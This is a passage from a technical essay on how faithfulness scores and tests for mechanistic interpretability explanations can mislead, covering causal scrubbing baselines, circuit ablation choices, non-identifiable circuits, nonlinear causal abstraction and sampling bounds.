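which is less than half the 1.22 of the network scrubbed under the full hypothesis. On Redwood Research's scale, this constant guess would score

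(4.30 − 0.573) / (4.30 − 0.0003) ≈ 87%.

This happens because the baseline loss is so high. A reader who had only the 72% and the loss of 1.22 could calculate the baseline as 1.22 / 0.28, or about 4.36, which agrees with the measured 4.30 up to rounding. On a question with two answers, a coin flip has a loss of only 0.69. The baseline is much higher because the network is extremely confident. Shuffling its answers makes about 39% of them wrong, so for the average loss to reach 4.30, the loss on each wrong answer must average about 11, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about one in 60,000. Almost anything that avoids confident mistakes therefore scores well against this baseline.

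Redwood Research deliberately chose a baseline that does worse than a calibrated guess, because they wanted to explain why the network makes the guesses it makes. Someone who has no idea why would have to treat the guesses as unrelated to the inputs, and shuffling represents that situation. On this view, a constant guess would be the wrong comparison because the network never makes one. Scrubbing also leaves the network about as confident as before, so its remaining mistakes add a lot to the loss. Making its outputs less confident would probably bring the loss below that of the constant guess.

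The accuracies support part of this defense. Under the full hypothesis, the scrubbed network still classified 82% of strings correctly, against 74% for always answering "unbalanced", so the hypothesis did capture something about how the network tells strings apart. But having a good reason to choose this zero point doesn't make 72% of the distance from it a large amount. The table below puts the same experiments on three scales. Chan and colleagues published the losses, the accuracies and the scores relative to shuffling for the four hypotheses, and the other entries are calculated from those.

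| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered, from shuffling | Loss recovered, from constant guess | Accuracy recovered, from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads check counts and nesting | 0.30 | 93% | 48% | 77% |
| The same, plus the source of the counts | 0.55 | 88% | 4% | 67% |
| The same as the first row, plus nesting by position | 0.68 | 84% | −19% | 69% |
| Both additions | 1.22 | 72% | −113% | 54% |
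| No hypothesis, constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 0% | 33% |

A control experiment gives a more useful comparison than any of these zero points. The 88% hypothesis includes the claim that the counting heads depend on one particular head in the bottom layer. Replacing that head's output with its output on a random string still gave a score of 84%, so only the four-point difference is evidence that this head matters.

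A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote of these scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He added that a score like 95% would have inclined him to call an explanation basically correct, but he could not tell whether explanations with the actual scores were mostly right with minor gaps or too incomplete to be useful. In a later retrospective, a member of the team still considered the metric by far the most reasonable one available. He also said the results had persuaded the team to give up interpretability research.

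### One circuit, many scores

Most researchers who report circuits use simpler tests than causal scrubbing. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives the common definition, under which a circuit C is faithful to a model M if |F(C) − F(M)| is small, where F measures performance on the task. The definition does not specify how to remove the rest of the network.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identified six choices a researcher has to make when measuring a circuit's faithfulness: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what to replace them with, whether to treat token positions separately, whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier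 studies they compared had made the same six choices.

They then varied the choices on the GPT-2 small circuit that completes a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". Its discoverers had reported a score of 87%. That number is a share of a logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities, and the circuit's percentage is

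100 × (circuit's logit for "Mary" − circuit's logit for "John") / (model's logit for "Mary" − model's logit for "John").

Here 0% means no preference between the two names, and 100% means the same preference as in the full model. The score depends only on the difference between the two names' logits. If the model gives "Mary" a logit of 15 and "John" 12, and the circuit gives them 5 and 2, the circuit scores 100% even if a dozen other words now have higher logits than either name. A score based on loss would be lower, because loss depends on the probability of "Mary", which depends on the logits of every token in the vocabulary.

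The discoverers had obtained their 87% by ablating each component outside the circuit, replacing its output with its average over similar sentences with three different names. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole components, the scores were substantially higher. Ablating a component changes what every later part of the network receives from it, while ablating a connection changes what only one later part receives. Scores fell when they used activations from single sentences instead of averages, or when they ablated at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies. Across combinations of these choices, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Ablating connections at specific positions best matched the discoverers' description of their circuit, and it gave a median score well above 100%.

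The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. The circuit's discoverers averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Calculating the ratio for each prompt and then averaging the ratios gave much higher scores. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both averages are 2.5, so the first method gives 100%. The separate ratios are 75% and 200%, so the second method gives 137.5%.

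The circuit in this example doesn't match the model on either prompt, and the real circuit had a similar problem. The middle half of its scores on individual prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get that high because the ratio becomes very large when the model itself barely prefers one name. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not on many single prompts, and they recommended reporting the worst case as well as the average.

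Some of these choices have a right answer. A researcher who describes a circuit as a set of connections should ablate connections. Other choices depend on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known because a compiler had generated its weights from a program. The model's task was to report, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that were "x". One connection carried only information about positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation deletes that information and breaks the model, so by that test the connection belongs to the circuit. Resampling ablation replaces the information with identical information from another input, so by that test the connection doesn't belong. Which circuit is correct depends on whether the researcher counts keeping track of positions as part of the task.

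Earlier researchers had tested three automated circuit-finding methods on this model, and none fully recovered the correct circuit. The methods searched with resampling ablation or approximations to it, but the correct circuit had been defined assuming zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues matched the type of ablation and had every method search over connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

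Redwood Research argued that zero and mean ablation can hide a component's importance altogether. They imagined a network that normally relies on module M2 but has learned to fall back on module M3 whenever M2 outputs zero. Zeroing M2 triggers the fallback, so performance hardly changes and M2 looks unimportant. Resampling instead replaces M2's output with its output on a different input. The fallback doesn't start because the output isn't zero, and performance drops because M2 now carries information about the wrong input. The drop correctly indicates that the network was using M2.

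Corrupting information and restoring it also identify different components. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, corrupting just one changes nothing, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. If the network needs both, corrupting one removes the answer, but restoring just one doesn't bring it back. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) therefore combines the two interventions to find both kinds of component and tell them apart.

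Later scores have been no easier to interpret. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits for sentences whose opening words allow more than one grammatical reading. In a model with 70 million parameters, one circuit's logit difference was 3.48 times the full model's. In the larger model Gemma, another circuit's was only 0.07 times the full model's. As the researchers added features to the circuits, the score approached 1 slowly and unevenly. They also automatically included all the features at the smaller model's input and in its bottom layer, so even the score of a circuit with no other features depended on their decision about what needed explaining.

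The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark now ranks automated circuit-finding methods by two numbers. One measures how well a circuit performs, and the other measures how closely its performance matches the full model's. A circuit that scores 150% does well on the first and badly on the second. Using two numbers removes an ambiguity in the older percentages, but the choice of components is still unstable. When researchers scored the connections in GPT-2 on ten subsets of the data for the two-name task, 9.1% of them seemed to help on some subsets and hurt on others.

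### Partial explanations of large models

Researchers who study larger models usually replace parts of the network with more readable substitutes and report how much of the network's behavior survives. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in the network as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder replaces a multi-layer perceptron, the main transformer component that, unlike attention, processes each position separately. The transcoder takes the same input as the perceptron and predicts its output using a few features at a time.

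The usual score for a sparse autoencoder is also called loss recovered. The researcher puts the reconstructed activations back into the network, measures the loss, and applies the formula above, with the reconstruction in place of scrubbing. The baseline is commonly the loss when the same activations are set to zero. Zeroing everything at one layer can wreck a language model, so the gap between the baseline and the original loss can be very large. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, zeroing raises it to 12.0, and the reconstruction raises it to 3.3. The autoencoder then recovers 97% of the loss. But an increase of 0.3 means that the probability of the correct next token has fallen by about a quarter on (geometric) average, which is a large drop in quality for a language model. The percentage also measures only how well the features stand in for the activations, and researchers can compute it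 without knowing what any feature means.

*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, studies how features interact to produce a model's output. Its method trains a cross-layer transcoder to replace the multi-layer perceptrons of an 18-layer language model. Each of the transcoder's features can contribute to the output of several layers. For one prompt at a time, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features influence one another and the output. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* builds such graphs for other models. Besides features and input tokens, the graphs contain error nodes, each of which represents the difference between an original perceptron's output on that prompt and the transcoder's prediction of it.

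With error nodes included, the substitute reproduces the model's output on the prompt exactly, so comparing outputs would always give a perfect score. Anthropic's researchers instead measure how much of the influence in the graph passes through error nodes, with two scores. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that comes from features and input tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of total influence from the input tokens to the output that travels the entire way through features.

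The two scores can differ widely. Suppose every node in a graph receives 80% of its influence from features or tokens and 20% from errors. The completeness score is 80% regardless of the graph's depth, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or 51%, if the paths from input to output have three steps, and 26% if they have six. This is because the completeness score gives partial credit for nodes whose input is mostly explained, while the replacement score counts only explanations that reach back to the prompt.

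Both are percentages of influence within a graph for a single prompt. Loss recovered is a share of a gap in average performance over D, so a replacement score of 51% and a loss recovered of 51% measure different things. The graphs also use the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. For a prompt that an induction head completes, the graph can show that information about "urs" moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended to the position it came from, which was the main point of the mechanism claim. The replacement score can be high despite this omission, because it doesn't measure whether the graph explains attention.

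How small a circuit can be also depends on how much of the model's output it has to match. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a language model that, at any given size, best approximates the full model's output. In a variety of models, a small part made up mostly of early-layer components was enough to reconstruct the head of the output distribution (the few most likely next tokens), but matching the rest took more components. The same circuit could therefore be reported as explaining nearly everything if a researcher checks only the top token, yet leave much of the output unexplained if they compare all the probabilities.

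## Can a high-scoring explanation be wrong?

A false explanation can score 100%, and an unlucky choice of baseline or ablation can give a good explanation a low score. In causal scrubbing, a rise in the average loss counts against a hypothesis. An unchanged loss shows only that one prediction came true, and a false hypothesis can yield true predictions. One of the method's designers later regretted presenting it as a test of hypotheses and preferred to describe it as a way to compute from a hypothesis a strong prediction that researchers can then compare with the facts.

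### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, so it is hard to find out how often false hypotheses pass. A separate team avoided this problem by running causal scrubbing on small programs they wrote themselves and drew as graphs.

The first program adds four digits between 0 and 9 in the order ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃. The team wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which a program could take the digits, and measured the mean squared error of the scrubbed program under each. The intact program makes no errors. With the labels shuffled at random, the loss was 68.2. (The squared difference between two unrelated sums of four random digits averages 66, so this baseline is about as high as it should be.)

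Causal scrubbing ranked the 24 hypotheses sensibly. Exchanging x₀ and x₁ made no difference, since their sum is the same either way. Other changes raised the loss, and hypotheses that got more of the order wrong had higher losses. Suppose a hypothesis says that the first step adds x₂ and x₃. On the input [4, 9, 6, 1], the first step actually computes 4 + 9 = 13. Since 6 + 1 = 7, the test may replace that 13 with the first step's result on any input whose last two digits add to 7. One such input is [0, 2, 3, 4], where the first step gives 2. Replacing 13 with 2 makes the final sum wrong.

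### Errors that cancel

The team then looked for false hypotheses that pass. In their simplest case, a program should output 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1 (the XOR function), but it copies the first bit, so it is right on two of the four inputs. The false hypothesis is that it copies the second bit. The test can then replace the first bit at random as long as the second stays the same. The scrubbed program outputs a random bit, which is also right half the time, so the loss stays at 0.5. The team counted this as full recovery, but shuffling the program's outputs would also give 0.5, so the formula for loss recovered would divide zero by zero.

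Their second case doesn't depend on a useless program. The inputs are lists of digits followed by a last number that is either 1 or −1, and the task is to add everything up. The program adds correctly and then adds 2 by mistake, so its absolute error is always 2. The false hypothesis says that the program ignores the last number, which allows the test to replace that number at random. Four combinations are equally likely:

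| Last number in the input | Last number after the swap | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The average error was 2 before and after. Random labels gave an error of 6, so the false hypothesis recovered (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%, of the loss. With squared errors, the average would have risen from 4 to 6, but the hypothesis would still have recovered about 96% of the loss.

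Errors cannot cancel like this when a network has the lowest possible loss on every input. A swap cannot then lower the loss on any input, so an unchanged average means that the loss did not rise on any input either. Language models are far from this point because many next tokens are unpredictable.

An obvious remedy is to compare the scrubbed and original networks on each input separately. In the table above, the error changes by 2 in two of the four rows, so the average change is 1 instead of 0. Comparing the two networks' outputs directly also gives an average difference of 1. Researchers at Redwood Research had also started to look at losses on individual inputs.

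Keeping the average can still make sense, because it is sometimes what people want explained, for example when they ask why a model does well on a test set and whether it will do well elsewhere. Parts of a network can interfere with one another in ways that change individual outputs more or less at random but don't affect average performance. An explanation that omits this noise may still be right about why the model performs well, but an input-by-input comparison would penalize it for failing to reproduce every output.

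Another remedy keeps the average but lets an adversary choose among the permitted swaps instead of drawing them at random. The adversary can always replace the last number with 1, which would be harmless if that number didn't matter. This leaves the error at 2 for half the inputs and raises it to 4 for the other half, so the average becomes 3 and the false hypothesis fails. A true hypothesis passes whatever the adversary does, because all the swaps it permits are harmless. But a worst case gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is, because a nearly correct explanation with one bad input could look as poor as a worthless one.

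### Missing components and matching features

Contributions from different components can also cancel. Suppose component A raises the logit of the right answer by 2, B raises it by 1, and C lowers it by 1, for a total of 2. If ablation reduces a component's contribution to zero, an explanation that names only A also reaches 2 and scores 100%. A researcher would credit A with all of the behavior, although A supplies only two thirds of the support for the answer and the explanation omits C, which works against it. Adding C makes the explanation more complete but cuts its score to 50%. The score returns to 100% only when the researcher also finds B.

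The omission is worse if C acts only on certain inputs, like the suppressing parts that worried Redwood Research. An adversary who knew about C could help here too, by proposing a second hypothesis for the researcher to test together with the first. The joint test could show that the credit given to A depended on leaving C out.

Two features can also be impossible to tell apart on D. Suppose every restaurant review in D is positive and every hotel review is negative. One researcher says a component detects positive reviews, and another says it detects restaurant reviews. The two features have the same value on every review, so causal scrubbing makes the same swaps for both hypotheses and gives them the same score, whatever the component does. Comparing outputs one by one or choosing the worst swap doesn't help, because no permitted swap separates the features.

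Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same problem in a method with a mathematical guarantee. A sparse shift autoencoder learns features from pairs of texts that differ in some of their concepts. Given suitable data, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the features it recovers won't represent either one separately. The guarantee still holds, but it covers only what varies independently in the data. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, a positive hotel review could help separate sentiment from topic if every hotel review in the data had been negative.

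### The same outputs by different steps

Quicksort and mergesort both sort lists. Quicksort picks one item, separates the smaller items from the larger ones, and repeats this on each group. Mergesort sorts the two halves of the list separately and then merges them. The two are extensionally equivalent, meaning they give the same output for the same input. If a researcher says only that some part of a network sorts a list, the claim is true of both algorithms, and no test of that claim can distinguish between them.

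An explanation can score perfectly and still mislead readers about how a program works, especially when one way of computing the result seems obvious. The team that built the synthetic programs wrote one that takes two numbers from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁. Their hypothesis was that it checks whether x₀ > x₁. The scrubbed loss was 0, as it should be, since the two conditions are true for the same inputs. But a reader would probably conclude that the program compares the numbers directly, when it compares their reciprocals.

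The usual reply is that researchers should specify which parts of the network perform which steps, and this works for sorting. Suppose a network uses mergesort, but a researcher believes it uses quicksort and claims that a certain component holds the items smaller than the first one. Those items are 1 and 2 for both [3, 1, 4, 2] and [3, 4, 2, 1], so if the researcher is right, swapping the component's activity between the two lists should not change the output. The component actually holds the sorted first half of the list, which is 1, 3 for the first list and 3, 4 for the second. After the swap, the network sorts the first list by merging 3, 4 with 2, 4 and outputs 2, 3, 4, 4, so the false hypothesis fails the test.

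The extra detail doesn't help with the reciprocals. Even if a researcher added that one component holds x₀ and another holds x₁, causal scrubbing would not detect the error. It uses a hypothesis only to determine which inputs share a value, and two numbers are equal exactly when their reciprocals are equal. Detecting the difference requires examining how the numbers are encoded, for instance by allowing only linear translations, as Palumbo and colleagues suggested. The difference can matter outside D. With x₀ = −1 and x₁ = 2, the program answers "yes" because the reciprocal of x₀, −1, is less than the reciprocal of x₁, 1/2, but x₀ is not greater than x₁.

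### How many explanations fit one network

In each of these cases, at least two explanations pass the same test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough to list every candidate circuit.

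Their first network computes XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. An explanation had to specify which logic gates (such as "and" and "or") the network uses and where it computes them. They looked for explanations in two ways.

In the first search, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subset of neurons and connections on its own and kept the circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, treating activations on one side of a chosen cutoff as true and those on the other side as false. A reading was valid if every gate gave the correct output for its inputs. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

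The second search began with algorithms. XOR can be written as "at least one input is true, and not both", or as other formulas with different intermediate steps. For a given formula, the researchers looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They tested each match by replacing an intermediate value with the one from a second input, in both the formula and the network, and checking whether the outputs still agreed. The share of cases in which they agree is called interchange intervention accuracy. With only two formulas, they found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, some for each formula.

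As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. The researchers also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these.

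These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. In an example network, one formula has a neuron compute "both inputs are true" and another has it compute "not both", but they differ only in whether a high activation counts as true or false. Other pairs differ more. A neuron in that network computes "not both" if the cutoff is −0.003 and "neither" if it is 0.321. Its activation evidently has at least three levels, depending on how many inputs are true, and each reading merges two of them.

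For that network, the first search, which involved no swaps, produced 114,230 explanations. The second produced 12 matches from four formulas, two of which differ only in what counts as true. The totals measure different things, but the gap suggests that interventions on internal values rule out many candidates. They still left more than one in nearly every network.

### When the translation does the work

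The second search assumed that whole neurons hold an algorithm's intermediate values. This assumption is usually too restrictive for larger networks, because information about one concept is spread over many neurons. Researchers instead train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to each variable in the algorithm. To test the match, they replace the values of those coordinates with the values from a second input, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. An algorithm that passes such tests is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that responds to interventions as the network does.

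In most studies, the map is linear, which in practice means a rotation or reflection of the activations. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map may be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it. The proof needs five assumptions:

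1. The possible inputs can be listed, as finite strings of text can.
2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions roughly explain why the result holds. Different inputs produce different activations in the layer, so an unrestricted map can identify the input from its activations, compute the algorithm's intermediate value and write it into the assigned coordinates. After a swap, some coordinates come from one input and some from another. The reverse map can determine from this combination what answer the algorithm would give, and return activations that lead the network to that answer. The map and its reverse therefore carry out the algorithm, while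 the network only turns the chosen activations into an output.

Researchers want to use causal abstraction to tell which of two algorithms a network uses for a task. The theorem shows that they can't do this without limiting the map. Because of the fifth assumption, it doesn't show that a network that adds numbers also sorts lists.

In experiments, Sutter and colleagues got high scores even without the fifth assumption. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, which should end with the name that appears only once. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name was the first or the second to appear. They tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published versions from throughout training. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random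 weights. It also matched two small models that never learn the task.

Restricting the map to linear functions gave more believable results. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to master the task around training step 3,000. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance, while the most flexible map scored nearly 100% from the beginning. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the linear map seem intuitively right, but they could not justify the intuition formally. The linear map sometimes did better than the model, which suggests that it too may have learned part of the task. Growing evidence also suggests that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss those. Researchers therefore have to limit the map, but they have no principled way to choose the limit.

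The choice between linear and nonlinear maps can change where researchers conclude a computation happens. Sutter and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on a small network that checks whether the items in each of two pairs are equal, then reports whether the answer is the same for both pairs. With linear maps, they found the results of the two comparisons in the early layers but much less clearly in the third. With nonlinear maps, they found them in every layer, so the computation no longer appeared to have a specific location.

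Flexible maps do not always succeed, however. One algorithm for this task, which copies the first item and then does everything else in a single step, stayed near 50% accuracy with every map. The researchers attributed this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained. Accuracy was also low when they trained a map on some names and tested it on sentences with other names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for the inputs it covers, but not that anyone can learn it from examples or that a learned map will work on new inputs. Testing on new names would therefore have shown that the perfect scores on random models did not carry over. This test is a practical safeguard, but no theorem guarantees that a map that passes it is right.

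### Readable features in random networks

Research using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of learned features, has also found high scores on untrained networks. Researchers often grade these features automatically. A language model is given examples of text on which a feature is active and generates a description such as "names of rivers". It is then given new text with some words marked, and uses the description to identify which marks correctly show where the feature is active. If it identifies them accurately, the feature counts as interpretable.

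Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models. The gap was narrower for larger models than for the smallest ones.

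The scoring itself was not broken. In a control, the researchers gave each word new random numbers every time it occurred, so that no word had a stable representation, and scores fell nearly to chance. In the random copies, the same word always enters the network as the same numbers, and random weights can preserve that structure. Features of these copies tended to respond to only one word or a few. A description such as "the word *river*" may therefore be accurate, but it would be a mistake to infer from its score that the network had learned something.

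Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activate each feature. In trained models but not in random ones, features became less tied to single words in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. The researchers conclude only that the average score can't show that sparse autoencoders have found learned features in trained models, not that the autoencoders fail to find them.

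### What correlations, interventions and counterfactuals support

Joshi and colleagues trace many of these mistakes to researchers making kinds of claims that their evidence can't support. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of questions, which runs from association (do A and B occur together?) to intervention (does changing A change B?) to counterfactuals (in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence that answers one kind of question does not by itself answer the later ones.

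Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. Let h be the model's representation at some layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

| Evidence | Example | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | h predicts y across many prompts | "Refusal is decodable from this layer" | "This layer computes refusal" |
| Intervention | Replacing h with a chosen value changes how often the model refuses | "Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions" | "This is *the* refusal mechanism", or "it will work on new jailbreaks" |
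| Counterfactual | On one prompt that got past the model's refusals, a certain change to h would have made it refuse | "This change would have caused refusal in this run" | The same conclusion about other prompts |

An association between a layer's activity and the network's output is weak evidence that the layer causes the output, because another part of the network may cause both. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent language and pass that information both to the layer under study and, by a separate route, to the parts that produce a refusal. A decoder would then predict refusals accurately from the layer under study, even though that layer has no influence on them.

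An intervention would show that the layer has no influence, but it leaves other questions open. If replacing the activity of a set of components changes the model's behavior, then changing those components is enough to change the behavior. Changing other components might be enough as well. The experiment also doesn't show that the components are necessary, meaning that the model would have behaved differently without them.

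Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim and warn that such claims are mostly unverifiable without more controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for single components in a network with known weights. A researcher can run the same prompt twice, once with a component ablated, whereas a doctor cannot give one patient two alternative treatments at the same moment. It is harder to specify what stays fixed, as Joshi and colleagues also point out. In Redwood Research's imaginary network, M2 looks unnecessary if a researcher sets it to zero and lets the fallback module M3 respond. If the researcher also holds M3 at its original activity, the answer disappears and M2 looks necessary. Both experiments are easy to run, but whether M2 is "necessary" depends on which one the researcher means.

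Counterfactuals about concepts are much harder. To find out whether a model would have refused a request if it had recognized the request as harmful, a researcher has to know which change to the activations amounts to recognizing harm and nothing else, the same problem that arose with sentiment and topic.

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to see how often claims go beyond the evidence. They compared what each method can establish with what the wording suggests, treating verbs such as "encodes" as causal language. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This is an upper estimate, since a researcher who writes that a layer "encodes" a concept may only mean that a decoder can read the concept from that layer. Joshi and colleagues blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings.

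Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, have proposed judging interpretability by whether it helps with well-chosen practical tasks, so an explanation need not be the only one that fits. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practice task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed at the task but fail at the goal. This still requires a weaker form of identifiability, in which the evidence has to exclude only the rival explanations that would make a difference to the goal.

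The practical standard can also be hard to meet. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behavior in language models and tested explanations of it by editing the prompts. They then asked AI agents to predict the outcomes of such experiments. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

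### When several descriptions can all be right

The large number of explanations may not be a problem, because a network can have many correct descriptions. For example, "it sorts the list" and "it sorts the two halves and merges them" can both be true of the same program. Méloux and colleagues agree that explanations often coexist without conflict when they answer different questions or simplify to different degrees. Geiger (2025) develops a general theory of causal abstraction in which faithfulness comes in degrees. The theory covers causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders in one mathematical language.

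The reply works when one description is a coarser version of the other. Anyone who knows every step of a mergesort also knows that the list ends up sorted, so the two descriptions never make conflicting predictions about an experiment. It also works when two descriptions are translations of each other, like the two XOR formulas that differ only in whether a high activation counts as true.

Two descriptions can't both be right if they predict different results for the same intervention. Take the neuron with three levels of activation. "It separates two true inputs from fewer" and "it separates no true inputs from some" both correctly describe its activations. But suppose one researcher claims that the rest of the network uses only the first distinction, and another claims that it uses only the second. If the first is right, replacing the neuron's activation for no true inputs with its activation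 for one should not change the output. If the second is right, replacing its activation for one true input with its activation for two should not change the output. An experimenter can test both predictions. If neither replacement ever changed the output, the neuron's activation would have no effect, so at least one claim is false if the neuron affects the output at all. A dispute over how small networks carry out group operations (rules for combining elements, such as one rotation followed by another) also involves claims that conflict in this way.

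Each of the 85 XOR circuits can compute XOR with the rest of the network removed, so it is true of all 85 that they are sufficient, but at most one of them can be *the* circuit. This distinction matters to an auditor who wants to disable a harmful behavior by removing the circuit described in a report. The behavior may survive if the network contains another sufficient circuit that doesn't depend on the removed parts.

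## How far does a claim reach beyond the inputs it was tested on?

Before acting on a mechanism claim, an auditor needs it to hold for the prompts the model will receive later, but researchers have tested it only on a tiny sample from D. Statistics can estimate how well the claim holds across D to a known precision. However, D may differ from the later prompts. There is a simple bound on how much that difference matters, but it requires a number that people rarely have.

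### What 10,000 matching inputs establish

Suppose a researcher draws 10,000 inputs independently from D, and a circuit gives the same answer as its model on every one. Let p be the true share of D on which they disagree. One draw shows no disagreement with probability 1 − p, so n draws show none with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is very close to the 3/n used for the 2-SAT network, because ln 0.05 is about −3. For 10,000 draws the limit is 0.03%. If the true rate were higher, a sample this clean would occur less than 5% of the time, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%.

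Many scores are averages, such as the average probability of the right answer. The margin that Asiaee's certificates use for these comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Let X be a score between 0 and 1 with true average μ. For any positive number s, the average of e^(s(X − μ)) is at most e^(s²/8). If n scores are independent, their averages multiply, so e raised to s times the total excess over μ has an average of at most e^(ns²/8). A measured average that is too high by t means a total excess of nt. A positive quantity reaches a value v with probability at most its average divided by v, so

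Pr[measured average ≥ μ + t] ≤ e^(ns²/8 − snt).

The right side is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals e^(−2nt²). Doubling this bound also covers errors in the other direction. Setting 2e^(−2nt²) equal to 0.05 gives n = ln 40 / (2t²), or about 18,400 draws for a margin of one percentage point.

Neither number depends on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, so sampling works even for models that nobody could check exhaustively. But both numbers hold only under three conditions.

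Test inputs count as separate evidence only if they are drawn independently. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested an induction circuit on 40 passages of 300 tokens each. That is 12,000 tokens, but tokens in the same passage share a topic and often the same repeated names. If a circuit tended to work throughout a passage or fail throughout it, there would be only 40 independent results. A sample with no failures would then limit the failure rate to about 7%, rather than the 0.025% that 12,000 independent tokens would give.

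The score must also have known limits. Suppose a score is 0 on nearly all inputs but a million on one input in 100,000. Its true average is 10, yet 18,400 draws have an 83% chance of missing every large value and giving an average of 0. The loss of a language model has no upper limit, and neither does the ratio of logit differences that reached tens of thousands of percent for the GPT-2 name circuit. A researcher can cap the loss at, say, 10, but the margin grows with the range, so 18,400 draws then fix the average only to within 0.1. The whole gap between the intact model and the model without induction heads in Redwood Research's experiment was 0.053. (Bounds that take account of how much the scores actually vary are often tighter.)

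Finally, the researcher must fix the hypothesis before drawing the test sample. This condition is the easiest to break when software searches for the explanation.

### Rare failures and different inputs

A failure rate of 0.03% still permits 300,000 failures in a billion uses, and the guarantee doesn't require them to be spread evenly across different kinds of input. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attempt to get dangerous instructions, and a circuit that supposedly explains refusals is wrong about every such attempt but right about all other prompts. Its overall failure rate is 0.01%, well within the limit. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no such attempt.

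An auditor who knows which prompts matter can sample them separately. Ten thousand independent attack attempts with no disagreement would put an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate for such attempts. But the auditor needs a way to draw typical attempts, and attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working.

The effect of such changes has an upper limit. The total variation distance between two distributions D and D′ is half the sum, over all inputs, of the difference between their frequencies:

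TV(D, D′) = ½ Σ |D(x) − D′(x)|.

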